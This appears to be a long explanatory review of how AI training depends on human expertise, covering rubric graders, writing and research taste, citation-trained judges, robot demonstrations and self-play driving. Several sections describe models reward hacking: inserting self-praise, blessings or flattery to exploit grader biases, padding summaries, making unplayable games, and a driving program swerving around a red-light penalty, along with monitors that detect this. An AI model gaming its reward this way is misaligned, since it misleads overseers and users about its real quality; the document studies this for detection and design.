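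They tested four features: certain words, phrases that bless the reader, self-praise and a particular format. Each was used with HealthBench and with a set of general instructions, which made eight runs. In six of them, the model learned to exploit the bonus, and the total kept rising while the rubric score fell or levelled off. The table shows how the trained models then did on HealthBench:

| Training on HealthBench | Score afterwards |
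|---|---|
| None | 42.8 |
| Rubric only | 47.4 |
| Rubric plus bonus for certain words | 44.4 |
| Rubric plus bonus for blessing the reader | 43.2 |
| Rubric plus bonus for self-praise | 36.1 |

Self-praise made the model worse than it was before training. The other two exploits eliminated most of the improvement it would otherwise have made. Real graders may have weaker biases than a bonus of 0.5, but they can also have several at once. Other teams have reported self-praise, flattery and a preference for long answers in ordinary rubric training.

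The time it took to learn an exploit varied widely. With HealthBench, the model began to exploit the bonus for blessings at step 68, but didn't begin to exploit the one for self-praise until step 460. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that the timing depends on how often the feature appears in good answers to begin with. Early in training, blessings were about as common in good answers as in bad ones. The odds of self-praise were about half as high in good answers, so as the model learned to give better answers, it also tended to praise itself less. The same pattern held across all six runs, though that is a small sample. A developer who stops checking after 100 steps could therefore miss an exploit that begins much later.

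Exploits usually spread quickly once the model had found them. The required format spread more slowly, probably because the model had difficulty producing it. When asked directly for that format, the untrained model succeeded only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other three features.

The researchers then tested whether AI systems could find the start of the hacking from the training records alone. The records contained the tasks, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate rubric scores or any mention of the bonus. Two simple monitors, which examined the model's answers one step at a time, missed the hacking in three of the six runs, which were the three HealthBench runs. Giving one of the monitors the scores didn't help.

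An agent designed to detect the hacking found it in every run. It compared answers from early and late in training, guessed what had changed, measured how common the change was, and estimated when it began. Its best version's estimates were off by an average of 20 steps per run. General-purpose coding agents also detected all six cases, but their estimates were off by 33 to 70 steps on average. Comparing answers from different stages of training seems to be key, because a single answer that compliments itself can look harmless. But each test run contained only one artificial bias, and finding several natural ones at once would probably be harder.

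### Where expert time is best spent

Examples, criteria and checks on the grader all still improve the result, but they suit different fields. Public code contains a huge number of human repairs, so a method like VARL can easily use them to teach style. Good examples from medicine and law are harder to collect because much of the work is confidential. In those fields, an expert's time is probably better spent writing criteria, since one rubric can grade any number of attempts while one example shows only a single good answer.

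This advantage depends on experts writing the criteria themselves. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said domain knowledge and skill at prompting matter more than machine-learning skills for creating tasks. But another asked how a company can make sure its contractors aren't just using language models. If they are, the criteria reflect a model's judgement of what matters instead of the doctor's judgement the company paid for.

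The evidence is strongest for checks on the grader, which are needed even after careful preparation. When OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems, yet at least 82 of the 500 problems kept were faulty. The later audit found these by concentrating on problems that a strong model kept failing. Experts can therefore learn more from a model's attempts at a task than from reading the task beforehand. Attempts that look correct but fail reveal tests that are too strict, while attempts that look wrong but pass, like many of those METR's maintainers rejected, reveal tests that are too weak.

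For rubrics, the most useful check is to have experts grade a sample of answers from different stages of training without seeing the model grader's scores. If they read 100 answers at each of ten stages, that is 1,000 judgements, a tiny fraction of the attempts in a long training run. That should be enough to notice if most answers have begun to include self-praise. Finding a rare but dangerous medical error would take a larger sample or a deliberate search among the highest-scoring answers.

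OpenAI uses a more expensive form of expert judgement in GDPval, its test of professional work. Experts write the tasks privately, so models are less likely to have seen them, and trained reviewers judge each solution as a whole instead of by a fixed set of tests. OpenAI says this takes a lot of resources but is increasingly necessary. Reviewers couldn't grade every training attempt this way, but they could do it often enough to check whether a rubric's scores still match their own.

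## Do writing and research still depend on human taste?

Experienced writers who read the same two short stories will often agree on which is better, but none of them could write down a rule that always picks the better one. This suggests a practical definition of taste: experts in a field agree on which of two outputs is better more often than chance, but can't fully explain why. If they could explain it, they could put the explanation into a rubric, and without any agreement there would be no shared standard for a model to learn.

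In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked readers to compare pairs of literary excerpts. The study measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when people agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. Writers from leading American creative-writing programmes had a kappa of 0.41 when judging which excerpt was better written, while college-educated general readers had a kappa of 0.08. If the two options are equally popular overall, two of the writers would agree about 70% of the time, and two of the general readers about 54% of the time.

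Scientists seem to agree less than the trained writers did. A meta-analysis cited by Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* found a kappa of 0.17 among peer reviewers. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals. The preferences implied by their scores matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time. After the researchers discussed the proposals in pairs, the preferences they felt strongly confident about matched 68% of the time. Some of the early disagreements came from misreading a proposal, but others were real differences of opinion about which methods would work. By the definition above, these researchers share a taste in only some of their choices.

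Written criteria also seem to leave something out. Gong and colleagues gave 11 leading models criteria drawn from experts and asked them to sort management research ideas into four tiers, set by the standing of the journal that later published each idea. The models averaged 31% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. A much smaller model trained on about 4,500 past ideas, labelled only by tier, reached 59%. The labels must have carried information that the criteria lacked, although some of it may be about how journals behave rather than which ideas are good.

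### Whose taste?

A developer has to decide whose taste to teach a model, because a crowd, a group of experts and a single person can want different things. To please a crowd, the developer needs choices from a very large number of ordinary readers, since each choice is noisy and the noise averages out only over many choices.

General readers can't replace experts, though, however many there are. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' first experiment, general readers thought the AI excerpt was better written in about 57% of comparisons, while trained writers did in only about 27%. Ten times as many general readers would have made the 57% figure more precise, but wouldn't have moved it towards 27%. The results of *TASTE* suggest that experts should talk to each other and report how sure they are.

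Pooled choices from experts can still misrepresent any one expert's taste. If half of a group loves ornate prose and the other half can't stand it, the pooled data shows a tie, and a model trained on it would learn that the style makes no difference. Training a model to match one person's taste requires that person's own choices.

In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a system designed to learn individual researchers' taste. Seven researchers in quantum algorithms each compared 15 pairs of research directions to train the system and 10 more to test it. The system rates every direction on six criteria, including novelty and generality. It starts with a general model of how people weigh these criteria, adjusts the weights to fit one researcher, and adds rules for cases in which that researcher's choices depend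 on context.

Two of the researchers made opposite choices on the same pairs, so their tastes did differ. But the personal version scored 0.693 on the 70 test pairs, compared with 0.680 for the general model it started from, a gain of about one pair. Fifteen choices may be too few, or these researchers may have agreed on most pairs, which would leave a personal model with little to add.

### How choices become a score

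Chakrabarty and colleagues paid trained writers $75 to judge the quality of ten pairs of texts, or $7.50 a pair. At that rate, comparing each of the 5.3 million attempts in R1-Zero's training just once would cost about $40 million, so developers fit a reward model to a smaller set of human choices.

The usual formula for the probability that a reader prefers the first of two stories is the Bradley–Terry formula, 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the stories' scores. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make readers' actual choices as probable as possible. If four out of five readers prefer the first story, the best fit puts it ahead by ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39 points. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so a score of 3 has no meaning by itself.

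Even a reward model that predicts readers perfectly can make a language model's writing more uniform. Suppose 60% of readers prefer plain prose and 40% prefer ornate prose. Plain prose then scores higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 points. Training usually includes a penalty, of strength λ, for straying from the starting model. The trained model then follows the rule that Diplodocus used in Diplomacy and chooses each style in proportion to its starting probability times exp(score/λ). If it started with half of each style and λ is 0.1, it will end up writing plain prose 98% of the time, even though 40% of readers prefer ornate prose. With λ = 1, the model would match the readers' 60–40 split, but it would also correct its bad habits much more slowly.

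Designers have noticed a similar uniformity on the web. The investor and designer Ben Blumenrose says in Fast Company's *The remarkably human task of giving AI ‘good enough’ taste* that he can still recognise AI-made websites by their floating dashboards, pill-shaped elements and endless gradients. The article adds that the look of Anthropic's Claude Design, launched in April 2026, is already spreading across the internet. Neither observation shows that preference training causes the uniformity, since a model could also pick up a common style from its pretraining data.

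Reward models also make mistakes, and training exploits them. For example, readers comparing summaries may often prefer the longer one because the shorter one leaves out something important. A reward model can learn from this to reward length itself. Training then makes the summaries much longer than any the readers compared, so the model's scores are only extrapolations. The scores keep rising as the summaries fill with padding.

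Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect at OpenAI in 2022. Using human judgments throughout would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model instead and trained smaller reward models on its choices. They then optimised a language model's answers against the smaller models. The scores from the smaller models kept rising, while the score from the large model rose and then fell, a pattern researchers call over-optimisation.

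Models can still learn to satisfy a reward without doing the task well. *CogEvol* (2026) describes models that make interactive teaching pages, trained with a reward that combined fixed rules with ratings from a model that can process images. One version learned to make games that looked convincing but couldn't be played. It scored 18.8 out of 100 on games when a program tried out the controls. The team added such a test to the reward, and the released model scored 57.6. Human testers found that the share of unusable pages fell from 25% to 10%. The team could fix the reward because a program can check whether a button works, but no such test exists for whether a polished story is dull.

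Flattery can arise in the same way as padding. If raters tend to like answers that agree with them, the reward model will score agreement highly and training will produce more of it. This can also make a model too lenient to judge other people's work well. Gong and colleagues found that leading models put too many research ideas into the favourable tiers, and cite earlier work that links such leniency to training on human preferences.

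### What an author's books add

A model can learn to write well from good books as well as from preference data, and Chakrabarty and colleagues tested the value of the books directly. In their study, 28 trained writers and three AI models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang and Margaret Atwood. The writers and models got the same brief, which contained 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what should happen in the passage.

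The researchers then bought the complete works of 30 living authors and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's books. They cut the books into short excerpts, had GPT-4o describe the content of each, and trained the copy to write the excerpt from the description. They left the passages that the writers and models would later have to emulate out of the training data. The 28 writers and 516 general readers compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which, and the writers never judged their own.

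The results appear in the paper mainly as odds ratios. Converted to the share of comparisons that the AI passage won, they are:

| Readers | Question | AI working from the brief | AI fine-tuned on the author's books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Which is better written? | 27% | 58% |
| Trained writers | Which is closer to the author's style? | 29% | 74% |
| General readers | Which is better written? | 57% | 70% |
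| General readers | Which is closer to the author's style? | 51% | 80% |

The two AI columns cover different sets of authors, and the first mixes three models while the second has only GPT-4o, so it is fairer to compare them author by author. For the 30 authors with a fine-tuned model, fine-tuning raised the AI's win rate for quality in 24 cases, with a median gain of 13 points.

The models' pretraining data probably included many of these books, or at least a great deal about them. So fine-tuning may have taught the models little that was new and mostly changed which of their learned styles they used. A commercial AI detector identified 97% of the passages written in their default style, from the brief alone, but only 3% of those from the fine-tuned models.

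The detector's scores also show how a proxy for quality can fail. In the first set of passages, trained writers disliked those the detector scored as more machine-like, partly because they contained more clichés, so the scores could have seemed like a way to judge prose automatically. After fine-tuning, the scores no longer predicted what the writers disliked, although the writers still preferred some passages to others and agreed with each other more than before.

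The right kind of human writing therefore still improved the result. Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words of raw text cost a median of $81. Authors with more published work didn't get better models, but this compares different authors, so we can't infer from it what a fifth novel would add to a model trained on four.

The human competitors in this study imitated someone else's style for $75 a passage. Nobody asked readers to choose between the AI's version and the original author's. The brief also supplied the events of each passage, and inventing those is a large part of a novelist's work. According to Chakrabarty and colleagues, models at the time couldn't keep a story coherent over thousands of words without human help. All three models date from 2024, so newer ones may need the books less.

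*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports the same reversal among expert readers, and includes interviews with writers who learned that they had preferred the AI's prose. Many of them then said that the value of writing lies in the process and the intention behind it. Readers may also value these when they know who wrote a text. Blind comparisons can't measure that kind of value, and a model can't gain it by writing better sentences.

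### Human ratings or model judges?

Surge, a company that supplies human feedback to AI labs, argues that good taste will still require people. Its chief executive, Edwin Chen, told Fast Company that many in the industry wrongly expect a model trained on rubrics and benchmarks to reason its way to tasteful work. He thinks taste depends on what people care about, which a model has to learn from them. Surge has poets and other published writers compare pairs of outputs and say which they prefer and why. Contra, a hiring platform that offers a similar service, says leading designers, writers and editors can earn about $50 to $250 an hour for such work.

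Both companies profit if labs believe this. The writing experiment supports part of their claim, because trained writers and general readers gave opposite verdicts on the same kind of text, and a lab that surveyed only general readers would have found no problem. But the improvement came from published books and involved no ratings. It shows that human writing is valuable, and is much weaker evidence for the value of paying a poet to compare two AI poems.

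Human ratings also reflect decisions by people other than the raters. Nick Heiner, who leads Surge's work on RL environments, says that the outcome depends on the taste of both the experts and whoever runs the data project. Someone chooses the experts, writes their instructions and decides whose opinion counts for more. The customer then chooses what to train on.

The strongest argument for model judges is that they can read every attempt in a training run for a tiny fraction of $7.50 each. They can also agree with each other more than people do. Gong and colleagues' fine-tuned models had a kappa of 0.50 to 0.60 with each other, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 among the people who rated the same ideas. But these models learned from the same records, so they would share any mistakes that came from those records. A single model's judgments can also be inconsistent. When Baig and colleagues swapped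 the order of two proposals, the models' stated probabilities shifted by as much as 25 percentage points.

As with rubrics, a developer can have a model judge make most of the judgments and have people check them on samples from the latest version of the model being trained. Having three trained writers each judge 1,000 pairs would cost $22,500, which is little compared with the cost of a large training run.

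Chen thinks models with taste are inevitable "very soon", because one supposedly human quality after another has turned out to be a pattern they can learn. Heiner expects to need experts even then, because people will still have to say what they want. Both could be right if taste keeps changing. Blumenrose predicts that as AI-made websites get better, designers will turn to elaborate, personal ones that a model wouldn't produce. A model trained on last year's preferences would keep designing websites to suit them until somebody supplied newer preferences.

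### Choosing the next step in research

Research taste includes knowing which experiment to run next and when to give up on an idea. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a test of Claude's research taste. The company looked through sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It selected 129 moments when the researcher took what turned out to be a detour. It showed various Claude models the work up to that moment and asked them to propose a next step. Another Claude, which could also see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better next step.

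Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. With 129 moments, each figure has a margin of error of about eight points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

Anthropic chose moments at which the researcher was known to have gone wrong, so a score of 50% doesn't mean equal judgement. When it ran the same test on 127 moments at which the researcher had made a strong choice, the models won only about 20% of the time. If research consisted only of these two kinds of moment, a model that won 64% of the first kind and 20% of the second would win more than half the time overall only if the researcher went wrong at more than two-thirds of all moments. Anthropic's researchers presumably go wrong less often than that.

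Using Claude as the judge is another weakness. The judge knew how the researcher's choice had turned out, but nobody had tried the model's suggestion, so its flaws stayed hidden. Claude might also prefer ideas phrased the way it would phrase them. The 20% result is somewhat reassuring, since a judge that simply favoured Claude would have favoured it there too, but a smaller bias could still change the verdict in close cases. Human judges who didn't know the source of each suggestion would help to settle this, and testing some of the models' suggestions would help more.

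*TASTE* compares models' choices with human judgments on 92 pairs of proposals. It includes only pairs that one researcher, after discussion, scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would make the same choice 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 did so 60% of the time, and most other models did no better than chance, including some that lead on general tests. The margin of error is about ten points either way, so the ranking of the models is unreliable, but the gap between the best model and people is fairly clear.

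Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals in response to questions, and Fable 5 judged them much less accurately when both proposals in a pair answered the same question. It was right on 69% of the 74 pairs with different questions but, judging by its overall score, on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs with the same question, which is worse than guessing. The instructions told both people and models not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models often did so anyway. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models improved by 17 points on the same-question pairs. Focusing on the question, which is useful in an assistant, seems to have made the models worse judges, and that may be easier to fix than a lack of judgement.

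### Research with a score, and without one

AI agents can already do well on research problems that come with a score. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude agents the problem of using a weaker model to supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was the share of a performance gap that a method recovered. Two human researchers recovered about 23% in a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. People had also chosen the problem and how to score it.

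In a larger comparison in August, automated alignment researchers, which are agents that look for ways to make a model safer, competed with 28 AI safety researchers who had two and a half years' experience on average. Each person had up to eight hours to design a training recipe, and both sides worked against the same benchmarks. In all seven categories of failure with a human comparison, the agents' best recipe closed more of the gap in safety than the best human proposal. For deception, the difference was about 20 percentage points. The agents won at work that safety researchers do professionally, although eight hours is a short time for research, and a search that can keep testing recipes against a benchmark has a large advantage over a single proposal.

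Agents did much worse when they had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to GPUs to write its own paper. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would for a conference, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

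The agents managed the engineering without help, running hundreds of experiments and fixing nearly every fault in their computing environment. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed collaborators beforehand, and most expected the agents to get stuck on the engineering. The agents' first hypotheses also resembled those of the human authors. But the agents tested their hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial data, got weak results and abandoned them. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

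The agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft through repeated rounds of revision, and it raised many of the faults that the human experts later named. But it listed them beside numerous minor complaints, and the agents apparently lacked experienced researchers' ability to tell which criticisms are fatal. They treated them all as about equally important, adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they should have started again with better data.

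If AI reviewers can tell good papers from bad ones, developers could use them as a reward to train better agents. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility but can't test it, because both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and had already answered the questions themselves in their own way. Conference reviewing is also unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same submissions, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. Borderline scores for the agents' papers would have meant little, but these were at the bottom of the scale, and a run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions failed in much the same ways.

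How much human taste matters depends on how research advances. Anthropic argues that most progress in AI is incremental, with people scaling up a method, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, agents could speed up research enormously while people make a few decisions about direction. If the occasional new idea matters more than all the fixes, agents will mostly help people pursue their chosen directions faster, including the wrong ones.

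### Could later outcomes replace expert opinion?

Citations record which papers thousands of researchers found useful, and nobody has to pay the researchers for these judgments. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) built about 720,000 pairs of papers from the same field and period, with one paper cited much more than the other. They trained models with GRPO to pick the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts. A 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 82.7%. It reached 83.1% on papers published after the training period, so it hadn't merely memorised which papers were famous.

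The model also got better at predicting which of two conference submissions had the higher review scores, and it kept most of its gain when both papers were linked to the same senior researcher. It seems to have learned something general about what researchers value. But GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the main test without this training. The citation data brought a fairly small model up to the level of a much stronger one, and the experiments don't show what that data would add to a frontier model.

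Tong and colleagues then used a smaller citation-trained judge as the reward to train a model that proposes research ideas. Three leading language models rated its ideas above those of the untrained version 81.5% of the time. The figure was 73% when an ordinary model served as the judge in training, so most of the improvement didn't depend on citations. No human researcher assessed the ideas, and nobody carried them out. The result may mainly show that a language model can be trained to produce ideas that other language models rate highly.

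Gong and colleagues object that citations build up over years, depend on the journal's prestige and the author's network, and aren't available to anyone who has to judge a new idea. They use the journal's decision instead. Their best fine-tuned model placed 59.2% of the management ideas in the right tier, compared with 41.6% for the majority vote of a panel of editors and editorial board members.

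This test doesn't show that the model has better taste than the editors. An answer counts as right if it matches the tier of the journal that published the work, and the model was trained on thousands of examples labeled with that tier. The editors saw only the research question and the theory, while journals also consider the methods and results. Prestige and networks surely influence journals' decisions too. Gong and colleagues themselves treat the tier as a stand-in for quality.

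Outcomes can also help train a judge that won't see them when it decides. Fan and colleagues let one model see what happened after a proposal, such as later papers and citations, and use this to improve the written guidance for a second model that sees only the proposal. With the smaller of two OpenAI models they tried, the second model's agreement with reference choices rose from 57% to 67%. Similar revisions made without the later evidence resulted in 53% agreement. But the reference choices came from a panel of language models that had also seen the later evidence, so the result shows that hindsight can be passed to another model, not that doing so leads to better science.

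All such records cover only the ideas that someone pursued and published, so a model can't learn from them what would have become of the proposals that reviewers turned down. If reviewers have always undervalued some kind of work, a model trained on outcomes will learn to undervalue it too. Some important papers also attract few citations for years. And the link between an abstract and its citations comes from a time when nobody wrote abstracts to score well on a citation predictor. A model trained against that predictor would learn to write such abstracts, much as a model trained against a reward model learns to pad its summaries.

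Sales would be a poor guide to literary quality for a different reason. They reflect price and publicity as well as the taste of general readers, who already slightly preferred the prose that trained writers disliked. Chakrabarty and colleagues point out that readers might buy cheap AI-written books even when they know AI wrote them. A publisher could reasonably train a model on sales to get books that sell, but it would still need experienced readers to judge whether they were good.

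Replication, in which other scientists repeat a study to see if the result holds, is the outcome closest to a real check because it tests whether a finding is true, though not whether it was worth having. A model rewarded for replication alone would do best by making small, safe claims. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment had already moved some way in that direction, replacing their bold claims with cautious negative ones and supplying a script that reproduced every result. The people who knew the questions best still saw no reason to publish the papers.

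## Why do robots still learn from human demonstrations?

It is easy to tell whether a plug is in its socket, but each time a robot tries to put it there, the attempt takes time and wears the hardware, and someone then has to pull the plug out and put the arm back. If each attempt and reset took 30 seconds, the 5.3 million attempts in R1-Zero's training would keep one robot busy for about five years without a break. Plugging something in therefore meets most of the conditions for learning without demonstrations, but fails the one that requires attempts to be quick and easy to repeat.

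Robots can make far more attempts at a task in a good simulator than in the real world. Robots have learned to walk in simulation, and simulated cars have learned to drive, without human examples. But physical contact is hard to simulate accurately, and a car can't learn from a simulator what other drivers expect it to do.

### How people show a robot what to do

People record demonstrations for robots in three main ways. An operator can steer the robot by remote control while it records its camera images and movements. These recordings fit the robot exactly, but each hour of data takes an hour of both the robot's and the operator's time. With wearable capture, a person does the task while wearing sensors or holding a copy of the robot's gripper, so no robot is needed. First-person video from a head-mounted camera is easier still to collect in homes and workplaces, but software then has to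 work out where the hands were.

The head camera also records where people look. *ActiveScale* (2026) points out that people move their heads to search for an object or see past an obstruction, and a robot can learn these head movements together with the hand movements.

The simplest way to train a robot's policy, the network that chooses its movements, is behaviour cloning, which is supervised fine-tuning with movements in place of words. Its main weakness is that small errors add up. A robot that drifts slightly off the demonstrated path encounters situations that no demonstration covered, so its next movement is likely to be worse. If it had a 1% chance of an unrecoverable mistake at each step, it would complete a 300-step task only about 5% of the time.

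According to *EgoStudy* (2026), a robot can learn which movements to make from the tracked hands in a video, and what those movements do from changes in the scene, such as how an object shifts when a hand grasps it. But human and robot hands move differently, which limits how much a robot can learn from even perfectly tracked video.

Training on more human video still improves robots' performance. *EgoScale* (2026) trained policies for robot hands with many joints mainly on first-person human video, with very little robot data, and performance on real tasks rose steadily with the amount of video. *EgoStudy* cites another project in which carefully selected human demonstrations did better than an equal amount of robot data. By the test used for other fields, robots that handle objects have not outgrown human demonstrations. However, these projects did not test whether enough practice could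 replace human data.

### Practice that starts from one demonstration

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, tested how little human data a real robot needs if it can also practise. Their system, AutoSERL, learned six tasks on two robot arms. For each task, a person recorded one demonstration, and the team marked two points on it, a safe position and a later one where the robot was in stable contact with the object. The system then used the recording to guide the robot's practice:

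1. A window moves along the demonstrated path during each attempt. If the gripper is more than 2 cm from the nearest point in the window, the system steers it back to within 5 mm of that point, unless this would mean going backwards.
2. If the robot makes no progress for 20 steps near the object, the system returns it to the safe position and replays the demonstrated movements up to the point of contact.
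3. Once the robot completes the task with fewer than ten corrections in an attempt, the system stops correcting it.

The table compares AutoSERL with two earlier methods that each started with 20 demonstrations. SERL adds the demonstrations to the training data but doesn't correct the robot's attempts. In HIL-SERL, a person watches the training and takes over by remote control when the robot gets into trouble.

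| Task | AutoSERL training time | AutoSERL successes | SERL successes after the same time | HIL-SERL time to reach 50/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a USB connector | 8 min | 50/50 | 20/50 | 6 min |
| Insert a plug | 8 min | 50/50 | 0/50 | 8 min |
| Hang up a correction tape | 25 min | 50/50 | 6/50 | 60 min |
| Hang up a clothes hanger | 33 min | 50/50 | 0/50 | 48 min |
| Hang up a spoon | 35 min | 50/50 | 0/50 | 70 min |
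| Open a drawer with a hook | 45 min | 50/50 | 0/50 | 45 min |

One demonstration that guided the robot's practice helped more than 20 used only as training examples. With 20 demonstrations, behaviour cloning alone succeeded in only five of 50 attempts to insert the USB connector and two of 50 to insert the plug.

The demonstration supplied a safe route to the object and a way out when the robot got stuck, and both mattered. When Liu and colleagues kept the moving window but removed the recovery step, the robot learned the insertion tasks less well than with SERL, because the window could guide it into positions it couldn't escape.

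The demonstration helped the robot start learning and didn't limit how good it could become, as long as the robot didn't have to keep following it. For the plug, the team deliberately used a poor demonstration that took 99 steps, and the trained robot needed only 54. On the drawer task, success peaked and then fell if the system never stopped correcting the robot toward the human's path.

The tasks were narrow. The robot began each one 10 to 20 cm from its target, always in the same position, and could move only a few centimetres sideways. Fifty successes in a row are also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%. In a further test with the plug, the team varied the starting position by up to 3 cm, and AutoSERL still learned better than SERL, but the socket never moved. In *ReGIL*, Zhang, Verdoja and colleagues (2026) varied both the robot's starting position and the target's.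 Their robot also learned from one demonstration, and with less than an hour of practice it succeeded more than 75% of the time across three tasks.

Besides recording the demonstration, people labelled AutoSERL's attempts as successes or failures by hand. Liu and colleagues didn't try training without a demonstration, but SERL's zeros suggest that a robot without one would seldom have succeeded in the time available. They also expect their method to struggle with tasks that can go wrong in many ways, because a single recording shows only one way to recover.

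### Why walking is easier to simulate

In 2020, Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues reported that a four-legged robot had learned to walk in simulation, without human demonstrations, and could then cross real mud, snow and rubble, though it had trained on none of them. Falling over in a simulator does no damage. Training can also reward partial progress, so a robot that staggers forward for a second scores higher than one that falls at once.

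A walking robot mostly touches the world with its feet, and it can learn to cope with errors in how the simulator models that contact. Developers vary friction, weight and other properties at random during training, so the policy has to work for a range of values, which will probably include the real ones. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, found such variation essential even for moving a driving program from one simulator to another. They multiplied its steering and acceleration commands by hidden random factors between 0.9 and 1.1. Without them, the program steered too much or too little in the second simulator and made no meaningful progress.

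Handling objects leaves less room for error. A slightly tilted plug may slide in or jam depending on small details of shape and friction, and a simulator that gets those details wrong will reward movements that fail on the real robot. Cloth and food also change shape when a robot grips them. A hand with many joints has far more possible movements than a simple gripper, so a lucky first success is less likely even in simulation. Demonstrations help with both problems because they come from real contact and show movements that work.

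### A driver that never saw human driving

Driving is closer to walking, since a car should touch only the road. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator called Gigaflow that represents traffic as moving boxes on a map, without camera images. Copies of one small network control up to 150 cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians on a shared map, each with its own destination. Training covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days. At the reported cost of less than $5 per million km, the run cost less than $8,000.

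The resulting driver beat the best earlier systems on three benchmarks without training on any of them. On nuPlan, which starts from recorded traffic in four cities, it scored 93.8 out of 100, compared with 92.2 for the best earlier system. On Waymax, which uses Waymo's recordings, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged only five of these to be both avoidable and the driver's fault. In both tests, the other vehicles started from positions recorded in real traffic but then followed a formula for keeping a safe distance, so the researchers' claim that the system drove well among human drivers is too strong.

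In a longer test, the driver averaged 3 million km between incidents. American drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash, but they share the road with people who drive differently from them, whereas every other car in this test was controlled by a copy of the same careful driver. All of the work took place in simulation, with little modelling of what a real car's sensors would miss.

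### Did human-like driving emerge?

Gigaflow's reward has separate terms for reaching the destination, avoiding collisions, staying on the road, driving smoothly, keeping to the lane, making progress, not reversing and not running red lights, plus a small time penalty. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call this reward minimalistic. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, count nine individually tuned terms and consider this a laborious way to specify human-like driving. Eugene Vinitsky is an author on both papers.

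Both descriptions are partly right. The program learned to take turns when two lanes merge, and to turn around in several moves when the road is blocked, although the reward has no term for either. But people did specify that it should keep to its lane, drive in the right direction and stop at red lights. The program scored 0.62 on a measure of how closely simulated traffic resembles real traffic, better than several models that had learned from human driving.

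Sisask and colleagues tried to reproduce the approach on a map of Tartu in Estonia. Their networks were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and drove much worse. But the better of the two networks moved into the correct lane before turning in 127 of 128 tests, although the reward had no term for turning lanes. It also stopped for 39% of the pedestrians waiting at a crossing, with no reward for doing so.

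The self-play driving program didn't learn which car should give way. In 63 tests, one car approached a junction on the main road and another came from a side road with a yield line. The cars never collided, but the one on the main road gave way 59% of the time. Hiding the line changed the outcome in only one test. The two copies of the program had found their own way of avoiding each other, which worked between them but would be dangerous among people. Programs that learned Diplomacy by self-play also had trouble with human conventions.

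The program also learned to avoid the penalty for running red lights. The red line that triggered the penalty crossed only the lane entering the junction, so the car sometimes swerved into the oncoming lane and drove around it. This accounted for about 16% of the red-light violations the researchers examined.

A developer can fix that loophole by rewriting the rule. Giving way is harder to write a rule for, and Sisask and colleagues couldn't find a general procedure for deciding whether a car had yielded. They suggest adding human data for such cases, as Cornelisse and colleagues had done two months earlier.

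That team used a very simple reward, +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. They trained a small network to imitate recorded drivers, then penalised the self-play program for departing from its choices, much as Diplodocus was penalised for straying from human play in Diplomacy. They tested the result among recorded road users, who couldn't react to it:

| Human driving used for imitation | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Reached the destination without a collision or leaving the road |
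|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

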